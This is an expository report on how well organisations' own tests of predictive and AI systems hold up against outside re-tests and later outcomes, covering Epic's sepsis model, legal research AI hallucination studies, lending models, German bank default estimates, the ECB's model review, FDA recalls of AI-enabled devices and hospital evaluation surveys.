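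When researchers published further poor results for the first version of Epic's sepsis model, Epic replied that the results did not reflect its updated model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*. That was true, but in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version, while 95 were using the new one. Each hospital decided for itself whether to act on the published results and stop using the original version.

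The usage figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested the second version at four US health systems. Epic staff had told the researchers in a video meeting that the company's own tests gave an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. The researchers found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital and emergency visits, so this time the results were largely consistent with Epic's figure. The new version also outperformed the old one at every site. Its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers excluded scores generated after a clinician had shown signs of suspecting sepsis.

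False alarms remained common. When thresholds were set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. Michigan's figure was 13 per cent, close to the 12 per cent in the 2021 study, although the new version caught nearly twice the share of cases and sepsis was rarer among the patients in the test. The threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

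Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores during a patient's first hour if a blood count is not yet available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan, and the model gives no reliable warning before their sepsis begins. The study was not designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

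In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues measured how much the definition of sepsis alone can change a model's test results. They retrained the second version of the model on local records, then ran it silently at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. For the same visits and scores, the AUC was 0.85 under the CDC's definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.94 under the definition behind Medicare's quality measure.

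These figures also depend on which patients the researchers include. In about two-thirds of the visits in the Mass General Brigham test, the patient went home from the emergency department, and almost none of those patients had sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department, who are the only ones a ward nurse deals with.

Testers also choose whether to count patients or predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, tested the second version without local retraining on 31,951 visits to three Boston-area hospitals. The researchers first took one score from each visit, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest at any time for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86, in line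 with Epic's figure, and there were about six false alerts for every true one.

The researchers then compared the scores hour by hour with what happened over the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. When they also muted alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare staff repeated alerts, the AUC fell to 0.53.

The drop may be smaller elsewhere. At Wong and colleagues' hospitals, the model had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when the researchers counted predictions over a 12-hour period, though their method differed and they had retrained the model. Tuttle and colleagues accept that neither way of counting is fully satisfactory. But nurses receive alerts one at a time, so the hourly count is closer to how they experience the model.

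The people who ran these tests neither built nor sold the model, but most of them worked for hospitals that had bought it or were considering using it. Their work was therefore a kind of local evaluation that they chose to publish. They had access to the data they needed because the model's scores and the patients' outcomes were already in their hospitals' records.

### Legal research tools in 2024

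Lawyers can test an AI research tool without any client records, but they need the vendor's permission to use the tool. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Stanford and Yale, tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research from Thomson Reuters. It compared them with GPT-4, a general-purpose model that had to answer without looking up documents. All four products are now old, so the results are not a guide to what lawyers can buy today.

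The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions. Of these, 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 concerned particular courts or recent changes in the law. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. They registered the questions publicly on 22 March 2024, before running them, so they could not later drop questions the tools answered well. They entered each question into the legal products by hand and graded the answers themselves. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, checked 48 answers and agreed on 85 per cent of them.

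The researchers found that Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17 per cent of the questions, Westlaw's tool on 33 per cent and GPT-4 on 43 per cent, counting both false statements and citations that did not support the answer. With about 200 questions, the margin of error is roughly 5 to 7 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. The tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise, so these trick questions do not explain the hallucination rates.

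Westlaw's high hallucination rate may come partly from its longer answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. A longer answer has more room for at least one mistake. Ask Practical Law AI had a rate close to Lexis+ AI's, but it did not fully answer 62 per cent of the questions. It hallucinated on roughly half of the questions it did fully answer.

Vendors had made much stronger claims. A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval, in which the software looks up relevant documents before answering, "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". LexisNexis promised linked legal citations that were "100% hallucination-free". These claims were mainly about whether a cited case exists. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided, so the citation met the vendor's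 standard even though the answer was false.

A mistake like this can be harder to catch than an invented case. A lawyer who searches for an invented case will usually find nothing, but has to read a real one to discover that the answer misstates it. Magesh and colleagues found answers that stated the opposite of what a court had decided, including a decision by the US Supreme Court. Their broader definition therefore seems closer to what a lawyer needs to know, though graders have to use more judgement to apply it.

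### The vendors' replies

Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* reports that LexisNexis, which owns Law360, said its own data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination". LexisNexis also complained that the researchers had not contacted it, and said it had released a better version in late April 2024, after they had tested the old one. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters also said its internal tests had found a lower rate.

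A commentator quoted by LLRX, a legal technology site, points out that the vendors disputed the study without publishing the data behind their lower rates. Readers could examine the researchers' questions, the tools' answers and the grades, but had nothing comparable from the vendors. The vendors may still have been right about their own tests, especially if they counted only invented cases or used easier questions.

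The first version of the study, published in May 2024, had a more serious fault. It compared Lexis+ AI, a general research tool, with Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on how-to guides and similar material. Thomson Reuters said Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for case law research. According to LawNext, a legal news site, other critics also said the two products were too different to compare. One law firm's head of knowledge services put one of the study's trick questions to the Westlaw tool, which answered it correctly.

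Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. They replied that they had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times and the company had refused. By refusing, the company had decided which of its products outsiders could test. It gave them access after the criticism, and they ran the same questions on the Westlaw tool in late May. The tool hallucinated about twice as often as the product they had tested first, though it also answered far more questions accurately.

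### Newer legal tests

Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, has since run its own comparisons with the vendors' consent. Its *VLAIR* (2025) describes a test of three specialist research tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, along with ChatGPT. Large law firms supplied 200 questions and model answers, which the vendors did not see in advance. In July 2025 Vals AI put the questions to each product and to practising lawyers, who could use any research tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

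Accuracy made up 50 per cent of the grade, the quality of the cited sources 40 per cent and presentation 10 per cent. The AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 per cent. ChatGPT scored 80 per cent on accuracy, the same as the average for the specialist tools, but the specialist tools scored higher on sources. Scores were 14 points lower on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction.

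These results are much better than those of 2024, but they do not show how far the hallucination rate has fallen. Vals AI used different questions and gave partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80 per cent does not mean that one answer in five contained a hallucination. It also told the tools which body of law to search, which may have made the task easier. The lawyers may have lost marks for short answers that left out parts of the reference answer.

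Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in the research results. Vals AI tests products only with the vendor's approval and lets vendors withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. In Vals AI's first study, on tasks such as summarising documents, LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI after Vals AI had evaluated it, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

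A vendor may keep its scores out of a published report for reasons other than a poor result. Artificial Lawyer notes that three months passed between Vals AI's test and the report, and that a market leader has more to lose than a small rival if it comes second by a single point. But buyers can't tell whether a vendor withheld its scores for these reasons or because it did badly. The published scores come only from willing vendors, and the products most lawyers use are missing. Vals AI also discloses that at least one of the vendors it tested is a customer.

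Researchers can also test the lawyer and the tool together. In a randomised trial in late 2024, 127 law students did legal tasks with the specialist tool Vincent AI, a general model from OpenAI or no AI. Both AI tools made the students much more productive. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* reports that students using Vincent AI made about as many hallucination errors as those using no AI, but the general model introduced more. Such a trial is closer to how a firm works than a test of the tool alone, because the students could catch some of the tool's mistakes before handing in their answers.

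Newer products still make mistakes in practice. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a law office had prepared with CoCounsel, a current Thomson Reuters product, although the cases cited in the brief were all real. One brief is little evidence of how often this happens, but Magesh and colleagues counted errors of this kind, which the vendors left out of their claims.

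### Lending and financial advice

No outside test of a bank's credit model is as well known as the Michigan study, partly because the bank controls almost everything a tester would need, including the applications, scores and repayment records. Publishing these could help competitors, show applicants how to game the model or invite a lawsuit. Researchers who get a lender's data often have to agree not to name the lender, and supervisors must keep what they see confidential.

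Even with the data, testing a lending model is slow, because a borrower may take a year or more to default, and by then the bank may have changed the model. A hospital, by contrast, knows within days whether a patient developed sepsis.

Testing for discrimination is even harder. US law generally bars lenders from asking applicants their race except on mortgage applications, so a tester usually has to estimate it from names and addresses. Mortgage lenders report applicants' race, but the published data leave out credit scores. An outsider can therefore see that a lender rejects one group more often but can't easily tell how much of the difference comes from the lender's model.

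Outsiders can test a lender's system by asking for quotes. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, did this with Upstart, an online lender whose AI model used applicants' education. It compared hypothetical borrowers who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart's own tests, which the federal consumer finance regulator had summarised in 2019, had found no disparities that called for further analysis.

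Both results could be correct. Upstart had compared approval rates and prices across whole groups of applicants, while the advocacy group compared a few borrowers who differed only in the university they attended. The quotes show that the choice of university could affect the price, but they don't show how Black applicants fared on average. Testers can't easily go beyond quotes, because lying on a loan application to a bank is a federal crime.

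Researchers have had more success re-testing credit scores that many lenders buy, because credit bureaus sometimes share large sets of records. In 2021 the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that a widely used type of score predicted default less accurately for minority and low-income borrowers. They attributed most of this difference to sparse credit histories rather than the scoring formula. This kind of study doesn't test how a particular bank uses the score.

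General-purpose language models are easier to test because anyone can use them. In 2024 researchers at Lehigh University gave several of them mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's race and credit score. A Black applicant needed a score about 120 points higher than a white applicant to have the same chance of approval. Telling the model to avoid bias removed most of the gap. In 2025 the UK consumer group Which? asked popular chatbots questions about money, and both ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed a deliberate error in a question about the yearly limit on tax-free savings. These tests show what could go wrong if a firm used such a model without safeguards. A bank's own system would have different instructions, data and checks, which outsiders can't see.

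### How common the gaps are

Patel and colleagues come closest to a general comparison, though only for one company. They searched for every outside test of Epic's prediction tools published from January 2018 to August 2025 and found 22 studies. The table shows the six tools that had both an AUC from Epic and at least one from outside. When a tool had several outside studies, they combined the results.

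| Epic tool | Epic's AUC | Outside AUC | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of ward patients | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | About 0.62 | 2 |

Epic's figure was higher every time, but the difference was small for half the tools. Some of the larger gaps may also reflect which patients the outside researchers chose to study. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only cancer patients, and predicting who will die soon is harder among them than in a general population. The third covered adults aged 65 or over and found an AUC of 0.82, much closer to Epic's 0.89.

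A single good re-test can show that a maker's claim fails at a particular hospital or on a particular set of questions, which is enough to justify a local test before another hospital buys the product. But even many re-tests can't show how often makers' claims fail, because researchers don't choose systems at random. They tend to study products that are widely used or that they already doubt. They also tend to work at large teaching hospitals, and the second version of the sepsis model did worse at health systems made up only of such hospitals.

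Other kinds of selection make products look better. Patel and colleagues suspect that researchers are less likely to publish unfavourable results, and vendors tested by Vals AI can withdraw theirs. These opposing effects may partly cancel out, but the published studies can't confirm it. A regulator that can demand test data could find out through random checks like those in Gujarat. Such checks would also cover devices and credit models that no researcher has studied.

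## Loan defaults and medical device recalls as a check on in-house tests

Researchers choose which products to re-test, but some public authorities keep records that cover thousands of loans or products. Germany's central bank collects banks' estimates of how likely large borrowers are to default, and later learns which borrowers defaulted. The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices it has authorised and a database of recalls. Researchers can use these records to compare an organisation's own tests with what happened afterwards, without running the system themselves.

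### How a default estimate sets a bank's capital

A bank with an approved capital model needs less capital when it reports lower default estimates. Suppose such a bank has lent €1 billion to companies and expects to lose 45 per cent of what a company owes when the company defaults. If the bank estimates that 1 per cent of the loans will default within a year, it expects to lose €4.5 million, but if 1.75 per cent default, it loses about €7.9 million.

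Banks cover expected losses mainly from loan income and reserves, and hold capital for much worse years. The Basel formula uses the default estimate to calculate the loss that a bank should exceed only once in a thousand years, and the bank must hold capital for the part above the expected loss. For company loans with two and a half years to run, the required capital is about €74 million at an estimate of 1 per cent and €88 million at 1.75 per cent. A bank that reports the lower estimate needs about a sixth less capital, and can use the difference to make more loans or pay dividends.

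Under the formula, lowering the estimate saves the most capital on loans to safe borrowers. On €1 billion of loans, cutting the estimate from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent saves about €16 million of capital, while cutting it from 2.5 to 2.25 per cent saves about €3 million. But a bank also has a reason to want accurate estimates, since it uses them to decide whom to lend to and at what price, and data are needed to tell which motive is stronger.

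### What happened to German loans

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021, published in the Journal of Finance in 2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German company loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 had applied to use their own models, and these banks made about half the loans. For loans under approved models from 2008 to 2012, the banks predicted an average one-year default rate of 1.76 per cent, but the actual average was 2.59 per cent. In an earlier version of the paper (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016), the understatement was between 0.5 and 1 percentage point.

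Defaults exceeded the estimates in all five years, including the recovery, so the deep recession at the start of the period cannot fully explain the gap. Germany's introduction of the rules also provided a comparison group, because supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time. For several years, the same bank had some loans whose default estimates affected its capital requirement and others that still carried a standard charge. The 45 banks underestimated defaults on the loans where a lower estimate reduced their required capital, but overestimated them on the loans under the standard charge, where they estimated a default rate of 2.62 per cent and 2.17 per cent defaulted.

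The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of company. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that had borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, where the estimate affected capital at one bank but not at the other. Both banks were estimating the same risk of default, because a company that defaults on one loan normally counts as in default on all of them. The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower.

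The approved models were slightly better at telling safe borrowers from risky ones, probably because supervisors had first approved the models with the most data. A model can have an excellent AUC and still understate every borrower's risk, since halving all the estimates leaves the ranking unchanged. A validation report that gave only the AUC would not have shown the problem.

Behn and colleagues sorted the loans under approved models into four equal groups by the bank's own estimate:

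| Bank's estimate of yearly defaults | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured loans, from the estimate | Capital per €100, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Part of this pattern would appear even if every bank had been honest, because all estimates contain some error, and loans whose estimates are too low by chance will tend to fall in the top row. Loans whose estimates are too high by chance should tend to fall in the bottom row, but even there more borrowers defaulted than the banks had predicted.

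By a rough calculation, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76 per cent) more capital for the unsecured part of these loans if they had used actual default rates. About 70 per cent of the shortfall came from the loans that looked safest. The calculation probably overstates the error somewhat, because banks are meant to estimate a long-run average and these five years included a recession.

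### Did the banks know?

Banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated. Rates averaged 8.8 per cent on loans under approved models and 7.9 per cent on the others, and the difference remained when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company in the same year. The researchers take this as a sign that the banks knew the risk and set their rates accordingly. The evidence is only suggestive, because they had to infer interest rates from repayment records and could do so for just a small share of the loans.

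The understatement was also larger at banks with less capital, which had more to gain from it. The estimates at the best-capitalised banks were not too low.

The banks understated defaults mostly on new loans. Under approved models, estimates understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, for loans made in the year after the new rules began than for loans made in the year before. The banks do not seem to have tampered with estimates they had already made, because the estimates for loans in an existing portfolio did not fall when supervisors approved a model for it.

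This could have happened in at least two ways. These models often take account of a loan officer's opinion, for example of a company's managers, and an officer who leaves out a bad impression lowers the estimated risk of default. Competition could also lead to underestimates without anyone withholding information. If several banks compete for a borrower, the bank whose model gives the lowest estimate of risk can offer the best terms and will tend to win the business. A bank could then test its model carefully on past loans, pass it, and still underestimate defaults, because it would be attracting borrowers whose risk the model had underestimated. Behn and colleagues accept that competition may explain some of their results, but think it fits poorly with the interest rates. They do not accuse the banks of fraud.

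Supervisors had approved all these models, and banks had to validate them each year. One reason nobody caught the problem is that supervisors looked at one model at a time. If a bank estimates a default rate of 1.76 per cent for a portfolio of 500 loans, it expects about nine defaults a year. If the true rate is 2.59 per cent, there will be about 13. But even if the estimate were right, 13 or more defaults would happen by chance about one year in nine, so a supervisor could not easily prove the bank wrong. Behn and colleagues could see the pattern because they had nearly 240,000 yearly observations from all 45 banks. They also had an estimate of interest rates, which supervisors did not see.

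### Evidence from other countries

Two teams have found similar behaviour outside Germany. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied large US loans that several banks had made jointly. Fifteen banks reported default estimates for nearly 15,000 such loans between 2010 and 2013, so the researchers could compare different banks' estimates for the same loan at the same time. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. The gap between the estimates of a bank with little capital and one with plenty could reach one percentage point, when the typical estimate was 0.7 per cent.

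The same bank also reported lower risk when its own capital was lower, which a permanent difference in optimism between banks would not explain. The gap was wider for private companies, about which outsiders know less. In the published version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) warn of "the perils of regulation premised on self-reporting".

Plosser and Santos compared banks' estimates with one another, not with later defaults, so they show that the estimates differed in a self-serving direction but not which were right. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their capital. The two teams use the shape of the Basel formula to explain opposite patterns. Behn and colleagues found the most understatement among the safest loans, where a small cut in estimated risk saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos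 found more among risky loans, where a bank needs a bigger cut to save the same amount. Each argument is reasonable, but the motive of saving capital is harder to test if it can explain both patterns.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, studied trading rather than lending. A bank with a trading business reports its "value-at-risk", a loss it expects to exceed only rarely. If it expects to lose more than €10 million on one trading day in 100, its losses should exceed that amount on two or three days in a year of 250 trading days. Anyone with the daily results can check the bank's estimate by counting those days.

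Begley and colleagues used data from the US, Canada and Europe for 2002 to 2013. After a bank's equity fell, it breached its own reported limit substantially more often in the next quarter. In the first draft, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2014) reported three times as many breaches after a fall of one standard deviation. A bank's capital charge is its reported limit times a multiplier, which supervisors raise as a penalty if the bank has had too many breaches in the past year. But a bank that is short of capital needs relief immediately, and the penalty comes later.

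### The European Central Bank's review

The European Central Bank (ECB) began supervising the euro area's largest banks in 2014 and inherited hundreds of models that national supervisors had approved. It started checking them in 2016. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. These covered nearly all the models for trading risks, as well as the most important loan models and the data behind them.

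The investigators recorded more than 5,800 findings, meaning faults that needed the supervisor's attention, and rated about 30 per cent of them as severe. Among models for loans to households and small businesses, two-thirds of the investigations produced at least one severe finding about default estimates. For estimates of how much a bank loses when a borrower defaults, the share was 95 per cent of the investigations that covered them. Not every finding was a mistake by a bank. Some arose because national supervisors had read the rules differently or because the rules had been unclear, and others because investigators measured banks against standards that were still in draft.

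Banks' own validation teams had examined these models before the ECB did. The teams' organisation and work were among the most common subjects of the ECB findings that did not concern a particular model, and the ECB told banks to strengthen them. Some validators may have reported faults that managers then left alone, and the published results don't distinguish these from faults the validators missed.

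The ECB measured the effect of its review in risk-weighted assets. To calculate these, a bank multiplies each loan by a weight that reflects its risk. A €100 million loan with a weight of 50 per cent counts as €50 million, and at the basic minimum of 8 per cent the bank needs €4 million of capital for it. The review added about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets, a 12 per cent increase for the models it covered. At the same 8 per cent minimum, the banks needed about €22 billion more capital. Their main capital ratio fell by about 0.7 percentage points on average.

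The ECB's press release (2021) attributed the increase to banks holding more risk than they had estimated. The €275 billion also includes the effect of model changes that banks had asked the ECB to approve, and of safety margins that the ECB imposed where a bank had too few past defaults to support its estimate. The figure therefore measures the extra risk the supervisor made banks count, not the amount by which defaults exceeded their predictions. It also can't be compared directly with the 76 per cent shortfall in Germany, which covers only unsecured company loans in the years around the financial crisis.

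The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their internal models, provided they fixed the faults on time. It planned or issued 253 binding decisions, and 74 per cent of them contained at least one limit on how a bank could use a model, such as a compulsory addition to its estimates. These limits took effect at once and stayed until the ECB confirmed that the bank had fixed the fault. Banks had less than a year to make about a quarter of the required fixes and more than 18 months to make about a third. If a bank missed a deadline, the ECB could withdraw its permission to use the model.

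This is about as much accountability as an in-house test gets in any of the three sectors. An outside authority could demand the evidence, judge it against legal standards and make a bad result expensive. But the review took five years and was the largest project the ECB's supervisors had ever run. In the meantime, a model with severe faults could stay in use, though with a margin added to its capital figure if the faults made that figure too low.

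International regulators have also limited what a bank can gain from a low estimate. Under rules they agreed in 2017, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard method would give, once the limit is fully in force. The limit works even if nobody notices that an estimate is too low, but it also reduces the benefit to a bank whose loans really are very safe.

### How far this applies to AI

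Most of the models in these studies are conventional statistical models, typically regressions, which are formulas that researchers or bank staff fit to past defaults using figures from company accounts, such as debt, profit and sales growth. Such formulas are far easier for supervisors to read than a machine-learning model with thousands of inputs, but supervisors still needed years to find the faults.

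The incentive comes from the capital rule, so it would be the same for an AI model that did the same job. But it would not affect every model a bank uses. The German banks' in-house testing worked reasonably well on loans where the estimates had no effect on capital, and the estimates there were not too low. The testing became unreliable only where the supervisor used it. A regulator that starts to use companies' own AI tests as evidence should therefore expect the tests to change, and would need some record of outcomes to measure how much.

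### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Rules define what counts as a loan default, so it is clear whether each loan has defaulted. Nobody keeps a similar record of whether each output of a medical AI system was right. The closest substitute that covers many devices is the recall, in which a company corrects or removes a product that violates the law or could harm patients. Most recalls are voluntary, and the remedy may be a software update.

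In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall records and found that companies had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. The most common cause was errors in diagnosis or measurement, which led to 109 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices that used the 510(k) route.

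Devices for which the FDA's public summary reported no clinical validation were more likely to be among the 60 recalled devices (odds ratio 2.8, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If companies recalled 3 in every 100 devices with reported validation, that ratio would mean they recalled about 8 in every 100 of those without it.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, asked much the same question and got a weaker answer:

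| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Group at issue | No validation in the FDA summary | Summary unclear about whether there was a clinical study |
| Result, compared with devices with a reported study | Odds ratio 2.8 | Hazard ratio 1.39 |
| 95% interval | 1.6 to 4.7 | 0.84 to 3.52 |
| Main adjustments | Type of company, year of clearance, medical specialty | Hardware, earlier safety reports, medical specialty and many others |

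A hazard ratio compares how quickly recalls happen, allowing for how long each device has been on sale. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Ren and colleagues' interval runs from 16 per cent fewer recalls to three and a half times as many, so their study does not rule out that missing information makes no difference. They still describe missing information as raising the risk, because they had decided to do so whenever the model gave at least an 80 per cent probability that the ratio was above 1, a looser standard than most medical studies use.

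The interval also includes 2.8, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Their raw data look very similar. In the data that Ren and colleagues used, companies had recalled 13 of 505 devices with a reported clinical study (2.6 per cent), 17 of 218 without one (7.8 per cent) and 13 of 180 for which the summary didn't say (7.2 per cent). Combining the last two groups and comparing them with the first gives an unadjusted odds ratio of about 3.1. Most of the difference between the published results therefore seems to come from the analysis.

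It makes sense to adjust the 2.8 for whether a product is software alone or a machine, such as a scanner, with AI inside. Companies had recalled 12.1 per cent of the machines but only 2.1 per cent of the software, and a machine can fail in ways that have nothing to do with AI. Lee and colleagues counted 27 recalls for physical or biochemical hazards. If machines are also less likely to have a clinical study in their summary, part of the 2.8 is due to hardware.

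Ren and colleagues also adjusted for whether hospitals, companies or others had already reported problems with a device, which may hide a real effect. Suppose a company skips a clinical study, the software misreads scans, hospitals complain, and the company recalls the software. Comparing only devices with similar complaints will make the missing study look less important than it was, because those complaints are part of how it led to the recall.

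Ren and colleagues also had only 43 recalled devices and more than 30 possible explanations. To avoid mistaking chance for a pattern, they used a statistical method that pulls weak effects towards zero. This is sensible with so little data, but it would make a modest true effect look smaller than it is.

*PROACTIVE-AI* (2026), which describes a tool for predicting recalls, found that the number of patients in a device's clinical trials was the best predictor. It used Lee and colleagues' data, so it does not independently confirm their result. A link between missing studies and recalls is likely, but its size is uncertain. None of these studies can show that running a clinical study would have prevented a recall, because careful companies may both run more studies and build better products.

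Recalls are also a poorer measure than defaults because somebody has to notice the fault and the company usually has to act on it. Companies listed on a stock exchange made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Other possible explanations are that they sell more units, so faults are noticed sooner, or that they have better systems for handling complaints. A small company whose software misses tumours in a few hospitals may never issue a recall if nobody notices the errors.

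### What the FDA's review covered

Every device in these studies had passed FDA review, mostly through 510(k), which rarely involves a prospective study. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), the source of Ren and colleagues' device data, reviewed the public summaries of all 903 devices. Of these summaries, 56 per cent reported a clinical performance study, 24 per cent stated that there had been none, and 20 per cent did not include this information.

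Even the 505 summaries that reported a study often gave little detail. About half did not describe the study's design, 38 per cent described a study of past cases, 8 per cent a prospective study without random assignment, and 2 per cent a randomised trial. Only 36 per cent gave the device's sensitivity and 16 per cent its AUC. Fewer than three in ten gave results by sex. Fewer than one in four gave them by age, so a hospital with mostly elderly patients could rarely tell whether a device would work well for them.

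The FDA's reviewers may have seen more than these public summaries contain. The figures therefore show that outsiders can't judge most of the in-house tests, but not how many of those tests were bad. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers on the study by Lee and colleagues, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not been through clinical trials, a narrower category than clinical studies.

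Windecker and colleagues point out that a company applying through 510(k) may also claim equivalence to an older device that its maker has voluntarily recalled. The FDA can ask about the fault, but the rules do not forbid the comparison. If the evidence for the older device was weak, the evidence for the newer one can be weak too.

Some faults probably could not have shown up in any test on stored cases. In Ren and colleagues' data, the most common problems with recalled devices concerned how people used them. These affected 12 of the 43 devices, while software faults affected 11. A radiologist may rely on a triage tool for a type of scan it was never meant to read, or ignore its warnings because too many are false. A company that tests its software on 400 old scans will not learn about either problem, and neither will an FDA reviewer who reads the results.

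These studies can't measure the benefit of FDA review, because they include no devices sold without it. The FDA may have turned away many products that would have done worse. Still, the high share of recalls in the first year suggests that hospitals and patients are finding some faults that companies could have found earlier. Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA require prospective studies, or issue clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. With an expiring clearance, a company would have to account for how its product performed in use as well as for the test it ran beforehand. That would not help with decision-support software that the FDA doesn't review, which is also missing from these recall figures.

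## Surveys of what organisations test

Default and recall records can show how good a test was only if an organisation ran one. The best evidence on how often organisations test AI comes from US hospitals. The American Hospital Association, with funding from ONC, surveys them every year about their computer systems, and in 2023 and 2024 it asked whether they had evaluated their predictive models. The UK's financial regulators have surveyed banks and insurers about AI less regularly.

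### Two rounds of the hospital survey

In 2023, about 65 per cent of 2,425 hospitals used predictive models through their electronic records, for example to warn of sepsis or predict missed appointments. Of these, 61 per cent had evaluated the models for accuracy on local data and 44 per cent for bias, according to *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025), a University of Minnesota summary of research led by Paige Nong. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71 per cent of hospitals used such models in 2024, and that 82 per cent of these had evaluated them for accuracy and 74 per cent for bias.

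It would be easy to conclude that accuracy testing jumped from 61 to 82 per cent in a year, but the two figures measure different things. Hospitals could answer that they had evaluated all, most, some, few or none of their models. The 82 per cent includes hospitals that had evaluated only a few. The 61 per cent almost certainly includes only those that had evaluated all or most, because Chang and colleagues get nearly the same result from the 2023 answers when they count that way. Their figures allow a proper comparison:

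| Hospitals with predictive models that evaluated them for | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Bias, at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |

The share of hospitals doing some testing hardly changed, but more hospitals tested most of their models. Some of that increase may be due to a change in which hospitals replied, since the response rate fell from 58 to 51 per cent. Model cards can explain little of it, because vendors did not have to supply them until January 2025, after the 2024 survey had closed in September.

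The percentages are also easy to apply to the wrong group. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating healthcare AI, describes all 2,425 hospitals as users of predictive models, but MedTech Dive reports 1,696 users.

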